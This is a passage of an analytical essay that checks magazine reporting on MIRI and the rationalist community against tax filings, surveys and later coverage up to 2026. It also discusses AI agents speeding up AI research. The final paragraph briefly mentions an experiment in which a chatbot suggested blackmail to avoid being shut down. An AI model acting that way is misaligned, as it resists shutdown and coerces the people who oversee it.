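Some of the correct figures are more misleading than the slip. Frank wrote that men made up 88.8 per cent of respondents and that "78.7% were straight". Because the second number follows the figure for men, a reader could think the group was unusually conventional in sexual orientation too. In fact, this was the one respect in which it was unusually varied. A total of 319 people, or 19.5 per cent, gave another answer, mostly bisexual, compared with only a few per cent in national surveys of American adults at the time.

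A LessWrong member suggested reversing the sentence to say "21.3% were not straight", but this would not quite have fixed the problem, because that figure includes 19 people who skipped the question. Frank could have fixed it by adding the national figure for comparison.

He also gave "their average IQ" as 138.2. Only 506 of the 1,636 respondents, fewer than a third, reported an IQ, and nobody checked the scores. People who know their IQ and want to report it probably have higher scores than those who leave the question blank. The average is much weaker evidence of how clever these readers were than of how they saw themselves.

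### The founding and the money

Maisonneuve mistakenly names Tyler Emerson instead of the Atkinses in its account of the Institute's founding. The likely explanation is that Emerson ran the Institute at the time of the first Summits, so a reporter who learned about it through the conference might easily have assumed he had been there from the start. Harper's wrote that Yudkowsky had founded it with the support of a few people he had met at the Foresight Institute. Because it doesn't name these supporters, this account is less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

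The Institute's own record is helpful but imperfect. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* confirms that the Institute was founded in 2000 but doesn't name the founders, and it dates the change of name to February 2013, although the announcement came out on 30 January. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising post dated 6 December, uses the name "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" eight weeks before the organisation announced it. Someone must have replaced the old name later but missed an "SI" in the next paragraph. The change is harmless, but anyone who checks an old article against an organisation's website is relying on pages that the organisation can edit.

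Tax filings are a firmer source, and they can be used to check Frank's report that the Institute's revenue passed $1 million for the first time in 2012. They are online in a database of nonprofits run by the news organisation ProPublica, under *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Revenue | Of which donations | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $756,002 | $644,669 |
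| 2011 | $946,356 | $664,211 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,006,055 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $1,329,419 | $702,093 |
| 2021 | $25,558,423 | $25,771,321 | $6,805,494 |
| 2024 | $1,534,913 | $595,907 | $6,508,701 |

Frank was right about the million, but it overstates Yudkowsky's power to persuade, which he used it to measure. About 38 per cent of the Institute's 2012 revenue did not come from donors. It took in $295,086 from its programmes, which included the Summit, and $332,324 from selling assets, probably the Summit itself. Donations came to just over $1 million, but they had risen by half in a year, which supports a weaker version of Frank's point.

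Farman's 2010 article in *Maisonneuve* was also too generous in saying that the Institute had "soon found firm financial grounding", thanks partly to Thiel. The Institute was richer than at the end of 2004, when it had about $32,000, but its assets at the end of 2010 would have covered less than nine months of that year's expenses. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the earlier filings by a LessWrong member who was thinking of donating, warned that a large drop in donations would force the Institute to cut its work. The reviewer had expected to find many small donors, but found that the Institute depended on a few large ones for most of its money. In 2007, for example, Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. Tiku's emphasis on Thiel in the *Observer* was therefore justified.

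Later donations to MIRI complicate Frank's contrast between the rationalists and Ethereum. Frank ended his article with Vitalik Buterin as the hope for people who did not want a gifted few to save them, but Buterin later became one of ten donors who have each given MIRI at least $500,000. The ten also include the Thiel Foundation and two anonymous investors in Ethereum's currency, one of whom gave in 2021, the year of the $25 million.

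### MetaMed and Leverage Research

MetaMed, one of two organisations in Frank's article that did not last in the form he described, went out of business in 2015, the year the article appeared. HealthWorks Collective, a health-care site, confirms that Thiel invested in MetaMed and reports that the company formally started in August 2012 and had a staff of twenty-odd people. In the summer of 2013, Vassar told Frank that he hoped to run the largest convertible-debt offering in the history of finance.

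A member of the founding team later wrote that they had made many mistakes through inexperience, and deeply regretted some of them. This colleague also gave a different reason from Vassar's for starting the company. The founders knew of patients and relatives with scientific training who had found treatments that doctors had not, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, who designed the radiation therapy for his own bladder cancer. Medicine was evidently the purpose for at least one of the founders, but the Harper's article included only Vassar's view, which he gave to Frank, that the company was "not really about medicine".

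LessWrong members argued over whether the company's failure should make anyone think less of its founders, since most start-ups fail, including well-run ones. Some thought the flaws in the plan had been visible from the beginning. Vassar agreed that people should revise their opinions, "though others must decide the update size". He could hardly disagree, because he had presented the company to Frank as a demonstration that reason works. The failure is weak evidence against that claim, just as a success would have been weak evidence for it.

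Geoff Anders's group, Leverage Research, broke up in its original form in 2019, and he kept the name for a smaller institute that studies the history of science. In October 2021 Zoe Curzi, a former member, published a long account of the psychological harm that she said her years there had done her. Frank had treated the 300-step plan, the naps and the 105-hour week as comedy. He had met Anders when Anders was a visiting teacher at another organization's workshop, and he could not have learned from one class how Anders's own staff were faring. Curzi's account is one person's, and it concerns Leverage, not CFAR or MIRI, but calling a group a cult requires this sort of evidence, from someone who was inside it for years.

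### AI research by AI, 2015 and 2026

When Frank reported that AI specialists disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible, the question was almost purely theoretical, because AI systems did very little of the work of building their successors.

That has changed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, measures how much the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, speed up its research. It also considers what this implies about "recursive self-improvement", the process Yudkowsky had in mind. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

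The researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may account for some of the rise. The agents' performance varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*) but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

Figures from other laboratories support the same conclusion. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans could still supervise work that Claude "led", and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, which tests AI systems, calculated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought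 help from AI probably explained most of the difference. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment.

If AI makes research 1.9 times as fast and the multiplier stays there, progress is faster but steady. An intelligence explosion requires each generation of models to raise the multiplier for the next by enough to exceed the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. METR's single estimate cannot show whether that is happening.

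The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that it probably isn't. He thinks people too easily assume that delegating tasks leads to automating them, then to automating a whole process, to faster progress, and finally to an explosion, when each step needs its own evidence. He cites software engineering, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies, yet they shipped products only moderately faster and still needed engineers. He expects people to keep the work that is hardest to specify as a task, and so to remain the bottleneck. The precedent is useful, but it comes from an industry in which customers, managers and old code slow things down. An AI laboratory that tests models against benchmarks may face fewer such delays.

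Frank's statement that there is no consensus still holds, but the balance of opinion has shifted. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued the sceptic's case in September, and the blogger who published the essay introduced it by saying that belief in a fast take-off was widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs. In 2009, by contrast, a doctoral student at Berkeley told Forbes that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the subject.

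This is a success for the Institute's early argument, whose least familiar step was that machines would take over the work of improving machines. It also makes several objections reported in the articles look weaker. Critics in Maisonneuve objected that there was no proper definition of intelligence and no full theory of the mind, but engineers built systems that do research anyway.

Some of the Institute's beliefs have not held up. Yudkowsky expected AI to leap suddenly past human ability, and has admitted that he was wrong about that. Frank's alternative to an explosion, a spread of "weaker, more limited forms of AI", doesn't describe 2026 either. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers have an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and these agents are general-purpose systems that still fail at much of what they try.

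Productivity figures are also not evidence for or against the Institute's main fear, that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, since an agent can be excellent at checking training runs whatever its goals are. The figures do make the question more urgent, because they suggest there may be less time to answer it than most of Frank's computer science sources would have guessed.

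Frank also doubted that a team of gifted rationalists was the best defence, and that doubt has held up. The systems came from large companies with enormous computing budgets, and the handful of brilliant programmers whom Yudkowsky hoped to recruit in 2003 did not build a Friendly AI first. What safety there is depends largely on people staying involved. Narayanan considers the human bottleneck a good thing for this reason, and wants regulators to concentrate on any process that removes it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities and decided whether to release a system. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. By November, staff credited OpenAI's Codex agent with helping to produce key insights behind the company's newest model, and one researcher had "no confidence"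 that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

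## What later reporting took from these articles

Features about AI safety from 2025 and 2026 still had a group house, a workshop, a comparison with religion, a billionaire patron and an odd founder, all of which had appeared in the articles of 2007 to 2016. Later reporters may have taken these scenes, characters and comparisons from the earlier articles, or they may have gone to the same places and seen the same things.

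### What would show a template

Similarity alone cannot show that a later article borrowed from an earlier one. Citations would help, because a writer who names an early article has at least heard of it. It would also help to find early reporters reusing their old material, or later reporters including a scene or character that their own story did not need. Copied mistakes would be the best evidence. For example, a later article that repeated Maisonneuve's mistake about who co-founded the Institute would probably have taken it from there.

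The articles might also be alike without any copying. The community was small, so reporters met and described the same few people, some of whom, such as Michael Vassar, talked to one reporter after another. Rationalists also put their surveys, essays and quarrels online, where every new reporter could find them. Reporters were already writing about Californian movements in this style before the Institute existed.

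### Who cites the early articles

The clearest citation is in *Silicon Valley's Bonfire of the Vainglorious*, a book review by the historian McCray (2017). McCray remembered George Packer's 2011 profile for its picture of Peter Thiel driving down a Californian highway without a seat belt, a strange risk for a man who hoped to live much longer, but took nothing from it about the Institute. A later essay by befriendjamin, *Call Them Rationalists*, is commentary on Sam Frank's article rather than new reporting modelled on it. The essay praises Frank as "a bright and honest observer" and notes that he wins readers' trust by telling them about himself.

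Other writers who looked back chose different articles. The New Republic's *Inside the Tech Industry's Obsession With Immortality*, a 2017 book review, opens with *Wired*'s "Meet the Extropians" from October 1994. Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers* cites Nitasha Tiku's work at *The Washington Post*, not her 2012 cover story. Cade Metz's 2021 *New York Times* article on the blog Slate Star Codex mentioned a 2013 TechCrunch article about links between Silicon Valley, the rationalists and the neoreactionaries, who oppose democracy. Metz included it because, after it was published, the investor Balaji Srinivasan wrote to the neoreactionary blogger Curtis Yarvin that they could not let that kind of story gain traction. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far-right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) quotes Metz's passage.

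Later reporting rarely cites these articles directly. This is only weak evidence against borrowing, since newspapers print no bibliographies and reporters often read old coverage without mentioning it. But the claim that the early articles set the pattern for later coverage requires positive evidence, and the citations provide hardly any.

### Tiku at *The Washington Post*

Tiku is the best example of an early reporter who returned to the subject. Her *Post* story *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (July 2023), reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News, is about university student groups and does not mention her earlier article.

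In 2012 she had reported that Thiel's foundation gave at least $1.1 million. She covered funding again in 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and supporting people to work against rogue AI. Student leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year. *Washington Post article about EA university groups* quotes her article's subtitle, which used the phrase "billionaire-backed movement".

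Tiku also repeated the earlier comparison with religion, but she attributed it to critics, who told her that the movement's claims could sound closer to religion than to research. When she asked Gabriel Mukobi, who had helped start Stanford's group, about the charge, he said he understood why some people considered the movement cultish.

The story leaves out the parties and the relationships, and it never names Eliezer Yudkowsky. Much of it concerns two Stanford academics who taught a class on human extinction together and disagreed about AI. Paul Edwards thought people would stay too closely involved for machines to take over in the next 20 or 30 years. Steve Luby found the students' worries more persuasive, and said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have them. EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the Kool-Aid refers to the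 poisoned drink at Jonestown. One subheading reads "The 'EA Kool-Aid'", so someone who only skimmed the subheadings could have thought Luby was accusing the students, when he was defending their concern.

Tiku had new reasons to look into funding. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky had explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. By 2016, he was explaining why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. A reporter would have noticed such a large change even without having heard of Thiel's donations.

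### The same office

Mark O'Connell visited MIRI for his book *To Be a Machine*. The extract published in Slate, *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?* (O'Connell, 2017), describes an office with a whiteboard, explains the paperclip machine and mentions Thiel and Elon Musk. Frank had done all of this in Harper's Magazine two years earlier. Both writers also quote the same tweet, in which Musk hoped that people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but the tweet was public, so O'Connell may have found it independently.

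Clothes are prominent in both accounts. Frank had worn a mathematical T-shirt to impress Yudkowsky. O'Connell met Nate Soares, MIRI's new executive director, who wore odd socks and a green T-shirt with the words "NATE THE GREAT".

Unlike Frank, O'Connell went to see Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, who explained the problem through King Midas. Midas got exactly what he asked for, which was not what he wanted. Russell feared that people would similarly fail to tell a powerful machine clearly enough what they meant. Frank had told readers only that specialists disagreed, so O'Connell's readers can better judge whether the worry is confined to one unusual organization.

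Soares told O'Connell that fewer than ten people in the world worked full time on AI safety, and four of them were in the building. If he was roughly right, any reporter interested in the subject at that time would probably have gone to MIRI even without Frank's article.

### The same hotel

Metz's feature of 4 August 2025 begins in Berkeley, in "an old hotel" that "has become a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence". The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025) reprints the opening. The complex, now called Lighthaven, is the former Rose Garden Inn, where Frank attended his CFAR workshop in 2013. The two writers noticed different details, brocade in Frank's case and stained glass in Metz's. The organisation behind LessWrong now runs the place as a conference centre, which would explain the repeated setting without any borrowing from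 Frank.

A *Washington Post* feature of April 2026, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), is also set at a large Berkeley event space popular with the same community. The event marked the end of an eight-week fellowship for online video makers, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about novels. During the fellowship, 60 per cent of what they made had to be about AI's effects on society. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* covers a rival bootcamp. Aella, one of its organisers, complained that "nerds" did not know how to talk.

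These new courses resemble the CFAR workshops that Jennifer Kahn and Frank attended, but they are held to get publicity, so their organizers plan for reporters to attend. CFAR could tolerate a reporter at its workshops, which were meant to improve participants' reasoning.

Vassar was also still talking in 2025, when he met with Metz and Davis. He had met Farman, Frank and the reporter from The Independent by 2013. Metz particularly liked the scene of Davis's first meeting with Vassar in 2008. It would have suited an early conference report, but Metz got it from Davis's private diary and an old source.

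### Slate Star Codex and Becker's book

The two big features on Slate Star Codex fit the supposed template worst, because the press had become part of the story. The blog's author, a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander, took the blog down in June 2020 because Metz intended to print his full name. In *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media*, published in *The New Yorker*, Lewis-Kraus wrote that Alexander's admirers in the technology industry had made him "a mascot and a martyr" in their quarrel with the *Times*.

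Metz's own article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", followed in February 2021. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* called the headline absurd and noted that the article began with the blog's "homely, almost slapdash design". In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson complained that Metz, unlike Lewis-Kraus, never let Alexander speak for a few uninterrupted sentences. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* rated Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* article as probably the best neutral account so far. The two articles differ so much that the reporters were probably not copying the same model.

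Srinivasan appears in both Frank's *Harper's* article and Metz's later reporting. Frank quoted his 2013 prediction that people who met online would gather in the same places and might eventually form new nations. Metz had Srinivasan's private emails from the same year, which he could not have got from Frank's article.

The science journalist Adam Becker includes more of the people from the early articles. According to Karpf, in *Book Review*, Becker's *More Everything Forever* covers Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil, along with two philosophers of effective altruism, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. These men wrote the best-known works on the subject, so Becker could hardly have left them out. He also visited Trajan House, an office for effective altruists in Oxford, according to a reader's chapter notes on the book. His argument differs from Packer's and Frank's. The catalogue entry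 for the book (Becker, 2025) describes the billionaires' visions of the future as about "oligarchic power". Frank also worried about such power, but most of his article is about people who had very little of it.

### Temples and founders

Later writers could easily borrow the comparison with religion because it didn't require visiting the rationalists. O'Connell took the "obviously religious foundations" of the Singularity for granted. In *Book Review*, Aaronson summarized one of the questions in Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists as whether they were "just an unusually nerdy doomsday cult". Ben Popper had asked much the same question for *The Verge* in 2012, but by the time Chivers wrote, the comparison was so common that he didn't need Popper as a source.

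Some later comparisons also mean something different. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) quotes Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, from Metz's feature. Epstein thought the billions at stake and the lives transformed by the group's "eccentric vision" brought it close to being a cult. His standard is influence on the world rather than control over members, and many large companies would meet it. TIME's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026) uses "eschatology", which is close to Frank's word for Vassar, but applies it to anyone's picture of the ultimate future, including a socialist politician's, so it is much less of an accusation.

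Later reporting has kept the odd founder as a character type more than it has kept any particular person in that role. Tiku called Yudkowsky "messianic" in 2012. By contrast, Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an insider's account from 2025, reports that he has stayed out of community-building since the first rationalist group house, Benton House, and shows little interest in running a cult. Several people interviewed for it, however, thought his Sequences supplied the raw material for one.

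Jeffrey Ladish, who founded a research group called Palisade, fills this role in the *Post*'s 2026 feature. He has golden hair, wears a muscle tank and glides to the stage on inline skates. Readers also learn that he grew up as a Seventh-day Adventist, in a church that began after a failed prediction of Christ's return in 1844, and that he is no longer religious. The skates were real but unnecessary to the story. This is the closest thing to a character recurring without a new cause, probably because feature writers opening a scene look for whoever will be easiest to remember.

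Readers' complaints recur for a similar reason. When *The New Yorker* published a feature on the Bay Area's AI worriers in 2024, a post called *Among the A.I. Doomsayers* judged it "surprisingly good" but noted that Paul Crowley, who appears in it, had objected to its focus on people over ideas. *Harper's* returned to the subject in March 2026 with Sam Kriss's "Child's Play". *Rationalists* (jposopher, 2026) quotes a passage in which Kriss offers a choice of definitions for rationalism, from a major intellectual movement to a small network of friends and "polycules" (groups linked by polyamorous relationships). Alexander, who had agreed to take part, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* that the article was basically fine and that most of his quibbles were about emphasis. Some LessWrong members had said much the same about Tiku's article in 2012.

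### A "Californian cult" in 1995

On 26 March 1995 the British Sunday newspaper *The Observer* ran a cover story about the Extropians, *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), with a subtitle that called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan spent a Sunday with them in an apartment in Culver City, Los Angeles. Their founder had changed his name from Max O'Connor to Max More, and they had T-shirts, a handshake and their own vocabulary. Three of them had moved in together in Sunnyvale to "increase each other's productivity". One of the three, Romana Machado, said she was non-monogamous but not promiscuous.

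Much of this could appear in Tiku's or Frank's article with only the names changed. The politics are similar too. Max More wanted private owners for the oceans and the air. McClellan also mentions plans for a floating country made of old oil tankers, 16 years before Packer wrote about Thiel's colonies at sea. McClellan raised the question of elitism, as Frank later did with Vassar, and More assured him that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

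McClellan also found More's calm arguments drawing him in. O'Connell had the same experience at MIRI and could not decide whether the danger was a fantasy of self-important programmers or he was the deluded one.

The 1995 article was not unusual. IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* reports that Ed Regis went to the Extropians' first conference in 1994 and that his article for *Wired* made them much better known. Ronald Bailey's later reporting also began at a conference, the Summit. The 1995 article and Regis's both match dates in a list of Extropian coverage that a commenter posted in *Article about LW* during the argument over Tiku's story, so at least one LessWrong member had noticed the precedent.

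Reporting from 1995 and 2015 is alike partly because reporters were sometimes describing the same circle of people. McClellan named Robin Hanson as chief among the Extropians' thinkers. Hanson later blogged with Yudkowsky, and Frank's article mentions Hanson's idea of futarchy. The New Republic notes that Max More appears in O'Connell's book, running a company in Arizona that freezes the dead.

But reporters have also used this style outside that circle and outside California. They had written about est in a similar way since the 1970s. McCray gives an earlier example, a 1929 book that London's *Daily Herald* introduced with the headline "NO MORE SEX!" In it, the scientist J. D. Bernal proposed replacing parts of the human body with machines.

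### Five recurring elements

| Element | Before 2007 | First found in the articles of 2007–2016 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group house | Shared house in Sunnyvale, McClellan, 1995 | Mansion in Atherton, Harper's Magazine, 2015 | Benton House, Asterisk, 2025 |
| Workshop | Reporters at est, from the 1970s | CFAR weekend, Harper's Magazine, 2015 | Courses for video-makers, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Transformer, 2026 |
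| Rapture and other religious comparisons | "Californian cult", McClellan, 1995 | "Unofficial bible", Abate, 2007; "Rapture of the Nerds", The Independent, 2010 | "Temple", Metz, 2025; eschatology, TIME, 2026 |
| Billionaire patron | None in McClellan | Thiel, Abate, 2007 | Thiel and Musk, O’Connell, 2017; Moskovitz, Anchorage Daily News, 2023 |
| Odd founder | Max More, McClellan, 1995 | Yudkowsky, Tiku, 2012 | Ladish, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026 |

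Four of the five, all but the patron, are older than the Singularity Institute. In 1995 the Extropians had about 360 paid-up members, and More admitted that their institute was just scraping by. If the early features added anything to the older pattern, it was probably the rich patron and the fear of AI, which is missing from McClellan's cheerful article. Later writers had good reason to keep the patron, since there were soon more patrons with more money. O'Connell told Vice that if anyone did get to live forever, it would be Thiel and some other extremely rich people.

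The early articles applied an already familiar pattern to people who were afraid of AI, so it is too strong to say that they set a template. Some later reporters had probably read them, and Tiku had written one, but most of the similarities between the early and later articles can be explained by where the reporters went and whom they met.

### New in the later articles

Later coverage newly describes rationalists who hold power in companies. SFist's summary of Metz's 2025 feature counts a co-founder of DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic among the rationalists, whereas Frank's rationalists mostly hoped to influence such people. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023) brought allegations of abuse from people who had been inside the community to a general business magazine. It begins with a girl of 14 reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story. Coverage began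 to include violence with the arrests of members of the Zizians, a breakaway group linked to several killings, and with a firebomb thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. An OpenAI executive blamed the firebombing partly on the rhetoric of "doomers".

The groups have also begun to pay for their own coverage. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video that it paid someone else to make. People who worry about AI can now write their own headlines, which Frank's subjects could not do when an editor called them "apocalyptic libertarians". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the audience in Berkeley about his video on an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video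 flopped at first, but got 10 million views after he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", because of a detail deep in the research paper.
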